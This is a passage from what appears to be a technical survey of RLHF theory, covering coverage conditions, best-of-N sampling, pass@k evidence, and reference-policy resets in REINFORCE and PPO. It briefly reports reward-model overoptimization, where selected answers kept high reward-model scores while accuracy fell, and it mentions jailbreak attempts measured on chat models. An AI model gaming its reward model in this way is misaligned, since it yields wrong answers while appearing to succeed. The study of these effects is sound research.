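So the algorithm has the fast 1/ε rate, which XPO's bound lacks. In the running example, with d = 4, η = 5 and ε = 0.01, the counts are 8,000 ratings and 170 billion generated responses. The second count is far too large for a problem with four possible responses, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better polynomial is possible. Coverage also affects computation after training, because the finished policy uses rejection sampling and needs about C_cov(π*) draws per response.

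### Why a better training loss is not enough

Online DPO and XPO get ratings only for responses drawn from policies in the class they are training. Foster and colleagues call this proper exploration. They prove that no proper algorithm can both use a number of ratings polynomial in d, η and 1/ε and run in time polynomial in d, e^η and 1/ε, even with the strong oracle. SpannerSampling does both. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices.

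The construction encodes such a logic problem in the features. Responses correspond to clauses of a formula, and θ corresponds to an assignment of true or false to its variables. A policy in the class puts almost all its probability on a useless null response unless its θ satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper algorithm must therefore come close to solving the logic problem before it can collect an informative rating. SpannerSampling keeps drawing responses, discards the null ones and collects ratings for the few with new features.

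This answers a question that Xie and colleagues raised about XPO. If the conjecture is true, no implementation of XPO is efficient on every linear problem. The result does not show how often ordinary language tasks resemble these formulas, and methods often work well in practice even when the worst case is hard.

### One token at a time

C_cov(π*) compares the probabilities of whole responses, so small differences per token compound. If π* makes every token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely than π_ref does, the whole response is about 21,000 times as likely under π* as under π_ref. The factor is about 10^21 if every token is 5% more likely, and about 10^301 if every token is twice as likely.

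Token-level coverage, C_cond, is the largest such ratio for a single next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Foster and colleagues point out that it can be at most 2 while C_cov(π*) is at least 2^H. The potential saving is easiest to see when only one text of 1,000 tokens is correct:

| π_ref's probability for each correct token | Expected draws of the whole text | Expected token draws if each token could be checked |
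|---|---|---|
| 1/50,000 | 10^4699 | 50 million |
| 0.9 | 6 × 10^45 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 23,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 2.7 | 1,001 |

The last column assumes feedback on every token, which raters seldom give. MTSS, Foster and colleagues' multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, gets ratings only for complete responses. It works backwards from the last token, fits a separate policy for each position, and restarts generation from prefixes it has already seen. The number of ratings it uses is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, and the number of tokens it samples is polynomial in those quantities and C_cond.

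MTSS assumes that, at every position, π* is π_ref's next-token distribution reweighted by the exponential of a linear function of known features. This assumption is strong, and linear rewards for complete responses do not guarantee it. In effect, the features of an unfinished response must indicate how good its continuations can be. Suppose one unknown string of 1,000 bits earns a reward of 1 and every other string earns 0. No moderate number of features could fit every possible choice of that string, and a learner would have to guess. The assumption is more plausible if partial progress is recognizable, as in a proof. A step in a proof can be a whole lemma instead of a token, since the guarantee does not depend on the number of possible steps.

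### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest search draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest reward. If π_ref gives a best response with probability p, all N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(pN). Averaging this bound over prompts gives C/N, where C is the response coverage. Huang et al. (2026) conclude that about C/ε draws per prompt are enough to return a best response with probability 1 − ε.

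The factor 1/ε arises because prompts differ in difficulty. In the running example, which has a single prompt, C/ε is 100,000 for ε = 0.01, but 4,600 draws are enough because the chance of missing D falls exponentially with the number of draws. Now suppose π_ref is always correct on 98% of prompts and is correct once in 100,000 draws on the other 2%. Then C is about 2,000 and C/ε is about 200,000, and lowering the failure rate to 1% takes 69,000 draws per prompt.

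All this assumes that the true reward picks the winner. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study selection by an imperfect reward model. For rewards up to 1, best-of-N falls short of a policy π by at most the order of

C^π/N + √(N e²),

ignoring logarithms, where C^π is the average of π/π_ref under π and e² is the reward model's mean squared error on π_ref's responses. More draws shrink the first term but increase the second. A worthless response with probability 1/N that the model scores as perfect adds only 1/N to the mean squared error, yet it turns up in 63% of batches of N draws. With the 4,600 draws above, e would have to be below about 0.0015 to keep the second term under 0.1. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the selected answers' scores under the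 reward model stayed high.

Huang and colleagues instead apply a chi-squared penalty when sampling. The resulting policy makes no response more than about η times as likely as π_ref does, compared with e^η times under the KL penalty. Rejection sampling therefore takes on the order of η draws, and drawing more never makes the guarantee worse. The drawback, as in offline learning, is that the target is closer to π_ref.

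### Responses that can matter in T rounds

We can also count the responses that are likely enough to affect the regret. The following illustrative calculation combines two published results but is not itself a published theorem.

Take any set S of responses and let m be their total reference probability. For an optimistic learner with estimates between 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues bound the regret by η times the sum, over rounds, of the average squared error under the policy in use. The squared error on any response is at most 1, and the policy gives S a probability of at most e^η m. Over T rounds S therefore adds at most

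η T e^η m

to the regret bound, even if the learner knows nothing about the rewards in S. If m is at most e^(−η)/T, this comes to no more than η. The learner then expects to produce a response from S at most once in the whole run.

| For T = 10⁶ and responses of 1,000 tokens | η = 5 | η = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio, e^η | 148 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Largest average ratio per token | 1.005 | 1.051 |
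| Total reference probability the learner can ignore | 7 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−28 |
| Most that the ignored responses add to regret | 5 | 50 |

At η = 5 the learner can ignore any group of responses that together make up less than seven billionths of π_ref's output. At η = 50 the limit is too low to check by sampling. The second row also shows how little the penalty lets the policy differ from π_ref on each token of a long response.

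The limit applies to the total probability of the ignored responses, which is much stricter than a limit on each one. With a uniform reference policy over K responses, each response may be extremely rare, but the ignored set must contain less than seven billionths of them. Practically all K therefore belong to the effective action space, which is the setting of the K-armed lower bound.

A language model's distribution over responses lies somewhere between uniform and concentrated on a short list. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of choices for the next token. Raising it to the power H gives the effective number of responses, which is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they studied, alignment tuning lowered the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall,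 and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Over 1,000 tokens, a constant branching factor of 12 gives 10^1079 responses, and 1.2 gives 10^79. Both are tiny fractions of 10^4699, but nobody could learn 10^79 unrelated rewards. The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, and a constant value of 1.01 would give only 21,000 responses.

Even that would not show that a learner can ignore all other responses. Yang and colleagues made these measurements using only the most likely tokens at each step, enough to make up 90% of the probability. After 1,000 steps, the remaining responses could hold as little as 10^−46 of the original probability. This truncation suits a study of typical output, but it removes the rare responses, whose total probability must be below seven billionths for a learner to ignore them.

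### When the reference policy shrinks the search

Pretraining shrinks the search if it puts probability on good responses. In the table of correct texts, raising the probability of each correct token from 1/50,000 to 0.99 cuts the expected number of draws from 10^4699 to 23,000. A reference policy that doesn't favor good responses leaves the search as large as before. If it is uniform over V^H responses and one of them is best, the response coverage is exactly V^H, the full number of responses.

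This can happen even when C_cov(π*) is small, since at η = 5 C_cov(π*) is at most 148 for that uniform policy too. A set S that the learner can safely ignore may also contain the only correct answer, and π* then gives that answer with probability at most 1/T.

If each token of the text has a reference probability of 0.99, log(1/p) is 10.05 nats. Suppose the text has reward 1 and every other response has reward 0. At η = 50, the regularized optimum almost always produces the text, and finding it by sampling from π_ref takes about 23,000 draws, which is feasible. At 0.9 per token, log(1/p) is 105, and the optimum at η = 50 produces the text with probability 10^−24. Raising η above 105 would make the text the most likely response under π*, but a learner that samples whole responses from π_ref would still need about 6 × 10^45 draws to find it, unless the features or feedback on partial responses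 guide the search.

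## Do pretrained language models meet the coverage conditions?

The number of draws needed to find a correct response depends on the probability the model gives it. On tasks with an automatic checker, researchers can estimate that probability by drawing many responses to the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues cited such evidence in 2024 to support their coverage assumption, and much more has appeared since.

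### Pass@k and the average of 1/p

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the model solves a prompt with probability p on each try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = E_x[1 − (1 − p)^k],

where the average is over prompts. Response coverage, as Huang and colleagues define it, becomes the average of 1/p when responses are simply right or wrong. The two are closely related. Reaching a correct response takes more than k draws exactly when the first k all fail, and adding up those chances gives the expected number of draws:

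E_x[1/p] = 1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + …

Response coverage is therefore the area above the pass@k curve when the curve is extended to infinitely many samples. An experiment stops at a finite k, so it can give only a lower bound. Because the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, never rises with k, response coverage is at least k × (1 − pass@k).

It can't give an upper limit, because the hardest prompts may account for almost all of the area. Take a test of 100 prompts:

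| Number of prompts | p | Contribution to the average of 1/p | Chance of solving each within 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5 | 1.8 | nearly 100% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 9 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Pass@256 is 98.3%, but response coverage is about 10,011, and a single prompt contributes 99.9% of it. If that prompt's p were a thousand times smaller, response coverage would rise to ten million, while pass@256 would fall by less than 0.001 percentage points.

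### What repeated sampling found

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 responses per problem from open models. MATH contains mathematics problems, CodeContests contains programming competition problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains real software bugs to fix. The last column below is computed from the lower bound just derived.

| Model | Task | Solved with few samples | Solved with many samples | Response coverage at least |
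|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 sample) | 56% (250) | 110 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) | 156 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) | 4,300 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) | 9,300 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) | 10,000 |

The Llama result is the most encouraging. Brown and colleagues used 128 MATH problems, so 98.44% means that the model solved all but two. Its response coverage still depends mainly on those two. If p were one in a million for each, they alone would contribute about 15,600.

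On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with k. The average over a benchmark falls much more slowly, roughly as a·k^(−b) for some constants a and b once most problems are solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to how difficulty varies across problems. They prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of p across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. This means the benchmark must have enough very hard problems to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

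For the Pythia models on MATH, the fitted b rises from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Even at 0.370, cutting the remaining failures by 90% takes about 500 times as many samples.

If the fitted tail continued to zero, such exponents would make response coverage infinite over the whole population of problems. With a density like p^(b−1), the average of 1/p contains the integral of p^(b−2) down to zero, which is infinite for any b up to 1. We can't tell whether the tail continues to zero, because 10,000 tries would almost certainly all fail whether p is 10^−7 or 10^−50.

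Not every measured distribution has such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied attempts to get harmful answers out of several chat models, where a success is a response the developer doesn't want. Most of the models showed a power law there too, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did not, because the attacks worked on every prompt within the sampling budget.

### Does reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

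Training with an automatic checker usually makes a model much more accurate on its first try. If it does this by making answers that the base model sometimes gave more likely, then the base model already covered those answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that this is mostly what happens. They compared base models, including Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each had one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 tries. Results on code and image problems were similar, although the starting models in those tests had already had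 some fine-tuning.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) raises the same objection to large-k results on any task with few possible answers. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that a model had solved. On the grade-school set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing can't account for most of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Code that must pass a full set of tests is also nearly impossible to guess.

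Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. These settings favour common text and give some responses a probability of exactly zero. The curves therefore describe a sharpened version of the base model, which may have better or worse coverage than the π_ref in the KL penalty.

Later work has found exceptions, many of them on tasks where the starting model was weak. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that ProRL, a method of prolonged training, lets a model solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that this gain was on puzzles about letter shapes, where the base model did poorly. It also describes a cleaner test, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of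 a family of synthetic puzzles within 128 tries, then solved them all after reinforcement learning in several stages.

*AuXSpec* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 tries per problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still shrinking, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

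For models that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the usual pattern reverses on one category of task. The base model was slightly ahead with one try (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model was about four points ahead with 64 tries. Factual recall looks more like the original finding, since in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) the trained models' lead on three sets of factual questions narrowed as the number of tries approached 256.

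The training recipe also affects pass@k. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pretrained model raised both. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum raised pass@256 above the base model's more consistently than standard training did.

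*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that an average can also hide gains on individual problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its success probability p is probably near 1/8, and at least one of 256 tries would almost certainly succeed. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it may harm performance on others. When training used only problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

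The disagreement is partly about what counts as beyond the base model. Suppose π_ref answers a problem correctly once in 100,000 tries. Its pass@256 is 0.26%, so a typical experiment would record the problem as unsolvable. With right-or-wrong rewards and η = 20, the regularized optimum answers it correctly 99.98% of the time. A trained model can therefore beat the base model on pass@k for every practical k and still be exactly the theory's π*.

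The theory does not settle how the learner comes to solve that problem. Unless it draws about 100,000 responses to the problem, it has to carry over something from easier ones. The evidence is consistent with the view that base models cover most of what short training runs on mathematics teach them, but that some tasks start with a p too small to measure.

All of these before-and-after comparisons use open models, and those with known sizes have at most 32 billion parameters. The comparisons don't measure how well the strongest current models cover the problems their developers now train on.

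### Why next-token loss can miss coverage

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the text in its training data. We might hope that a lower loss means better coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why it need not. They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = the probability that π_D(a|x)/π̂(a|x) ≥ N,

where π_D is the distribution of the data, π̂ is the model, and a is a response drawn from π_D. This is the share of good text that the model makes at least N times too rare. Cross-entropy equals a constant plus KL(π_D‖π̂), which is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. (The order is the reverse of the one in the training penalty.) An average can improve while the tail gets worse.

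Compare two models of the same data:

| | KL(π_D‖π̂), in nats | Share of good text made at least 1,000 times too rare |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the probability of every good response and spends the rest on nonsense | 0.69 | 0% |
| Nearly exact on 95% of responses, but makes the other 5% about 22,000 times too rare | 0.45 | 5% |

The second model has the lower loss, but the first is the better starting point for a search because drawing twice as many samples makes up for its fault everywhere.

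The loss is even less informative for longer responses. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e), so guaranteeing Cov_N ≤ ε with this bound takes N of about exp(KL/ε). If a model has a KL of 0.01 nats per token, the total over a 1,000-token response is 10 nats, and the bound requires about 10^44 samples for ε = 0.1, far more than models need in practice.

Maximum likelihood training directly penalizes missing coverage. If a model gives a training example only 1/N of its true probability, that example lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N relative to the true distribution. A model that does this on many examples can't have the highest likelihood. For a simple class of next-token models with d fixed features, Chen and colleagues show that the share of responses left uncovered after n training examples is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. In the same class, the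 KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the response.

This result assumes that the class contains the true data distribution and that training finds the maximum. Coverage can get worse with length under plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on a few examples at a time. The data must also contain good responses to the task for the model to cover them.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a graph reasoning task where they knew π_D. During training, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

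Nobody knows π_D for ordinary text, so developers can't compute the profile. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out texts that each rival makes at least N times as likely, then picks the checkpoint whose highest count is smallest. In the graph task, this method selected better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

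When a checker can verify answers, sampling directly from the model is a simpler way to test coverage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* finds that the higher a model's pass@k is before reinforcement learning, the higher it generally is afterwards.

In a parallel from robot control, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026, *Beyond Validation Loss*) had simulated robots attempt a task repeatedly from the same starting position. As pretraining went on, pass@k for large k peaked earlier than the average success rate. They then retrained policies on successful attempts from either an earlier checkpoint or the final one, which had similar success rates. On a threading task, the policy trained on the earlier checkpoint's attempts succeeded 37.1% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the policy trained on the final checkpoint's. However, large-k success did not rank every checkpoint. Among much earlier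 ones with lower average success, the best choice depended on the task and the training budget.

### How realistic is each condition?

Global coverage fails because C_GL is at least 10^470 for 100-token responses. Local coverage hardly helps, because a policy only 5.4 nats from π_ref can raise one response's probability from 10^−470 to 0.5%. Unless the learner's policy class excludes such policies, bounds that contain C_ρ are vacuous for language models. Developers can compute the probability a model gives to any particular response, so they can easily find violations of a proposed coverage limit, but they would have to check every response to confirm it.

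Single-policy coverage is easier to examine. Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong, the KL penalty is weak, as is common in practice, and the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The largest ratio π*/π_ref for that prompt is then close to 1/p unless p is extraordinarily small, so repeated sampling can estimate it for each prompt. But C_cov(π*) is the maximum over prompts, so one very hard prompt is enough to make it huge. If a model fails a problem 10,000 times in a row, 1/p is probably above 3,000, and the failures put no upper limit on it.

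Response coverage averages 1/p over prompts, but prompts with very small p can still make that average large. The measurements support a weaker condition, that p is at least 1/N on all but a small share of prompts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, that share is probably a few percent at N = 10,000. A developer can accept failure on those prompts because, with rewards between 0 and 1, failing on 2% of all prompts lowers average reward by at most 0.02. This is the most realistic of the coverage conditions, but it doesn't improve a bound that uses the full average of 1/p.

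Feature-level coverage, the linear form of D², is the hardest to judge. In principle, a developer could take the features of a reward model, estimate their matrix Σ from π_ref's responses, and compute φᵀΣ⁻¹φ for other responses, such as human-written answers or the trained policy's output. The repeated-sampling studies above instead measure whether a good response appears, while D² also depends on features found only in bad or bizarre responses. A feature that appears in one response in ten million will usually be missing from a million samples, yet it makes D² at least ten million. Reward models also usually change their features as they learn, but the theory treats them as fixed. Chen and colleagues leave "semantic" coverage, which would account for a model's learned representations, to future work.

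For open-ended tasks such as advice or essays, even the weaker condition is hard to test. These tasks have no natural line between success and failure, so a developer would have to choose a quality threshold and have someone judge which responses meet it. If one response in 1,000 is good enough, raters must read about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of finding one, or 300,000 for 100 prompts.

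An automatic judge would be cheaper but may miss good answers among the samples. When Brown and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, nearly every problem had a correct answer among them. Yet the accuracy of majority voting and reward models, which had to pick an answer without a checker, rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. An essay prompt has no answer key to check the judge against, so low measured coverage could mean either that the model rarely writes a good essay or that the judge fails to recognize one.

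## Does good coverage survive training?

The regret bounds account for the number of ratings but assume that once the learner has an estimate R̂, it can play the policy proportional to π_ref exp(ηR̂) exactly. In practice, developers change a model's weights through many small gradient steps, and each step depends on the model's current probabilities.

The basic gradient method is REINFORCE, on which PPO and GRPO build. It raises the log-probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. Take one prompt, and give each response a its own score θ_a, called a logit, with π(a) proportional to exp(θ_a). The closed form adds ηR(a) to each logit. A gradient step of size α on the regularized objective instead adds

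α π(a) (Q(a) − Q̄), where Q(a) = R(a) − (1/η) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

and Q̄ is the average of Q under π. The important difference is the factor π(a), which makes the logits of rare responses move slowly. In the running example, the closed form raises D's logit five times as much as B's, in line with their rewards. The first gradient step raises B's logit 16 times as much as D's, because B is 90 times as likely.

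### Coverage collapse

In the November 2026 paper that defines response coverage, Huang and colleagues prove that this factor can ruin a good starting point. Their example has one prompt. The best response has reward 1 and reference probability 1/6, a runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining probability of 1/2. Response coverage is only 6.

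The theorem concerns REINFORCE with exact gradients, started at the reference policy, for any ε up to 1/64, any step size α up to 1/5 and any penalty strength, including none. Suppose the expected reward is within ε of the maximum from step T onward. Then at some earlier step the response coverage was between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)), and

T ≥ e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε).

The expected reward rises throughout the collapse.

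At the start the average reward is about ½, so the best response and the runner-up are both about ½ above average. The runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises twice as fast. This makes the runner-up even more likely, which widens the difference in speed. It gains probability mainly from the worthless responses, but the best response loses probability too. The best response starts with a third of the worthless responses' combined probability and never has much more than four times that combined probability during the collapse, so it has almost disappeared by the time they have.

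With α = 1/5, the proven limits are:

| ε | Runner-up's reward | Worst response coverage, at least | Steps, at least | Steps with no penalty, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 | 10^270 |

The first row is uninformative because response coverage already starts at 6. The other rows show a severe loss of coverage but a tiny loss of reward, since a policy stuck on the runner-up loses only 3ε. This matters little to a developer who would accept the runner-up, but it matters more if the best response has some feature that the runner-up lacks and later training needs.

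Exact gradients are the favourable case, because a real run has to estimate the gradient from a batch of responses. If the best response has a probability of 10^−10, almost no batch will include it.

### Why the penalty acts too late

A strong KL penalty discourages moving away from a policy that covers the best response well, but it also prevents the policy from reaching the target. The reference policy favours the runner-up two to one, and Huang and colleagues show that staying within ε of the maximum requires η ≥ (log 4)/(3ε). Any such η makes the regularized optimum favour the best response by at least two to one. For ε = 0.001, η must be at least 462, so the penalty's coefficient, 1/η, is at most 0.0022.

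Suppose that with this coefficient the worthless responses are gone, leaving only the best response and the runner-up, and the odds of the best against the runner-up have fallen a thousandfold, from 1/2 to 1/2,000. The best response leads by 0.003 in reward, and the penalty adds 0.0022 × log 1,000, or about 0.015. Its lead in Q is now about 0.018, six times the original, but its probability p is only about 0.0005. A gradient step changes the log-odds by about 2αp times the lead in Q, which is 0.0000036 at α = 1/5, so raising the odds by 1% takes about 2,800 steps.

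The penalty's pull therefore grows with the logarithm of the fall, while the gradient shrinks in proportion to the fall itself. The penalty still improves the bound by slowing the growth of its exponent from 1/ε to 1/√ε.

The same problem can affect methods that don't look like REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues consider a squared-loss version of online DPO that fits differences in log(π/π_ref) to differences in reward, with π_ref fixed. If it draws fresh responses at every step, its expected gradient is a multiple of REINFORCE's, so it follows the same path at a different speed.

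### Resetting the reference

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference. Approximate policy mirror descent (APMD) starts from π₀ = π_ref and repeats two steps:

1. It makes the current policy π_t the new reference, so the target becomes the policy proportional to π_t exp(ηR).
2. It trains the next policy, π_{t+1}, to approximate that target.

If training hits every target exactly, the exponentials multiply and

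π_t(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(tηR(a)).

After t rounds, the policy is therefore the regularized optimum for the original reference with tη in place of η. In the running example with η = 5, the policies after one, two and four rounds match the η = 5, 10 and 20 columns of the opening table. The probability of D rises from 0.001 under the original reference to 0.106 after one round, 0.884 after two and 0.9996 after four. On this exact path, the probability of a best response never falls.

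With a fixed reference, the reward shortfall of π* is at most (log C)/η, where C is the response coverage. With resets, the shortfall after T rounds is at most (log C)/(ηT). This bound shrinks as T grows even if η stays near 1, whereas a fixed reference needs a large η to make the shortfall small.

Real training misses each target slightly, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues show that a miss of κ nats, measured by KL(π_{t+1}‖target), lowers the square root of a best response's probability by at most √κ. In the running example, the square root of D's probability starts at 0.0316 and can fall by at most 0.0093 if D is to keep at least half its original probability. Over 77 rounds, that allows a drop of 0.00012 per round, or a κ of about 1.4 × 10^−8.

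Their general theorem sets the tolerance at

κ ≤ 1 / (64 C T² log(eT)),

with κ averaged over prompts. The final shortfall is then at most log(2C)/(ηT). With η = 1 and C = 1,000, a shortfall of 0.1 requires the 77 rounds used above, each within 5 × 10^−10 nats of its target.

The theorem also guarantees that, for at least 78% of prompts when T = 77 and 84% when T = 10,000, every policy during training gives the best responses at least half their original probability. Tightening the tolerance 25-fold would reduce the share of prompts without this guarantee about fivefold.

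A few nearly impossible prompts can make C so large that this tolerance is unattainable. Another theorem avoids this by comparing the final policy with any chosen policy π and replacing C with the average of π/π_ref under π. For best-of-N sampling, that average is at most N, so a developer can aim to match best-of-256 with a tolerance based on 256, even if the reference policy never solves some prompts.

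### What the PPO variant costs

Huang and colleagues apply this to PPO-NoClip, a simplified PPO. In each round, it draws one batch from π_t and uses that batch for K gradient steps on the penalized objective. At each step, it reweights each response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under π_t.

The analysis assumes linear softmax policies, with logits and rewards both linear in the same d fixed features. Let B be the largest norm of a feature vector times the norm of the reward's parameter vector. With η = 1/B, no response becomes more than e⁸ times as likely during the round as it was under π_t, and the target never makes a response more than e⁴ times as likely as the current policy does. These limits prevent the gradient from vanishing when the current policy is far from the target.

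Up to logarithms, there are B/ε rounds, and the tolerance κ is of order ε²/(B²C). Each round needs about 1/κ gradient steps and d/κ responses, so the totals are

- CB³/ε³ gradient steps, and
- dCB³/ε³ rated responses.

The d/κ term again comes from the fast rate. By the KL identity, missing the target by κ nats lowers that round's regularized objective by κ/η, and the batch size grows with the reciprocal of this loss. If it grew with the square of the reciprocal, the total would be of order 1/ε⁵.

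In the running example, where d = 4 and B = 1.14, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 1.5 million gradient steps and 6 million responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Finding D by sampling takes far fewer responses, a thousand on average, but training produces a policy that makes this search unnecessary.

For small enough ε, these polynomial counts are far below the exponential number of steps that REINFORCE needs on the constructed problem. CB³ is about 17 on that problem, so the bound for PPO-NoClip is roughly 17/ε³ steps. At ε = 0.001, that is 17 billion steps, while the proven minimum for REINFORCE is 680. The two bounds cross a little below ε = 0.0001, so at larger values only the experiment supports resets.

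Other versions have similar guarantees. PPO-Lite adds clipping, which caps how much a reweighted response can contribute to the estimated reward. This gives a sample bound for nonlinear policies if each round's optimization succeeds, but no bound on the number of gradient steps. It is still unknown whether clipping could preserve coverage without a KL penalty. The squared-loss method behind Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models measures log-ratios against the current policy, which implicitly resets the reference. Its bounds grow like ε^(−7/2) because the method subtracts the average reward, which differs slightly from the correct normalizing term.

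### The experiment

The paper's experiment uses one small problem with exact gradients and no language model. Huang and colleagues changed the theorem's example to make the collapse easier to see. The best response has reward 1 and starts at probability 1/16, the runner-up has reward 0.8 and starts at 1/3, and 100 worthless responses share the remaining probability. For REINFORCE, they chose the strongest penalty whose optimum still has a reward of 0.991. Both methods ran for 10,000 steps with α = 1, the fastest of the three step sizes tried in preliminary runs with a fixed reference.

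| Method | η | Gradient steps per reset | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, fixed reference | 23.6 | no resets | 7,364 |
| PPO-NoClip | 0.78 | 100 | 2,911 |
| PPO-NoClip | 0.78 | 10 | 520 |

The collapse begins with the first REINFORCE step, which, by the update formula, raises the expected reward from 0.329 to 0.356 but lowers the best response's probability from 0.0625 to 0.0616. The reward then plateaus for a long time before that probability recovers.

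With 100 steps per reset, PPO-NoClip reaches 0.99 in its 30th round. Exact mirror descent would also need 30 rounds, so these inner loops seem to solve their subproblems well. With 10 steps per reset, PPO-NoClip solves them less accurately and needs 52 rounds, but it takes less than a fifth as many steps in total. For the same accuracy, the theorem requires 444 rounds, each within 7 × 10^−10 nats of its target, which is much more than this problem needs. Without resets, the strong penalty would have held the reward at about 0.47.

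The results show the predicted plateau and a way around it, but on a problem designed to produce the plateau, so they don't show how often such plateaus occur in language-model training. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so learning from a common good answer may raise or lower the probability of a rare better one. The theory covers shared weights only through fixed linear features, and it treats a whole response as one action.

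### Resets in training recipes

Developers were resetting the reference before this theory appeared. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does so because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise an improved policy. It retrains the reward model on new samples mixed with 10% of the old data, then makes the current policy the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason closer to the theory: the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference periodically balances exploration against stability.

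*Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference policy when training runs into problems. Extending one run caused a sharp drop in validation scores on Codeforces programming problems, and in other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence spiked. The resets replaced the reference and also cleared the optimizer's stored state, so the recovery cannot be credited to the new reference alone. Huang and colleagues also cite a more gradual variant, in which the reference is a moving average of the policy's past weights.

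These recipes suggest that resetting works in practice, but they are weak evidence for the theory's explanation of why. The theory combines resets with a penalty strong enough that η times the reward range is around 1. At DeepSeek-R1's published penalty strength, the comparable product was about 2,000 before any reset. The limited number of steps between resets probably did more than the penalty to keep the policy near each new reference. Huang and colleagues note that recipes commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch and either omit the penalty or set it as they would for a fixed reference. Their analysis favours a stronger penalty and a more thorough inner loop, but this combination still needs testing on a language model.

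### What happens to bounds for a fixed reference

Ji and colleagues, like the other papers on logarithmic regret, define regret against one known reference policy for the whole run. Resetting the reference changes the penalty and the optimum, so such a bound applies only within a round, with that round's π_t as the reference. Adding up the rounds gives regret against an optimum that changes with each reset.

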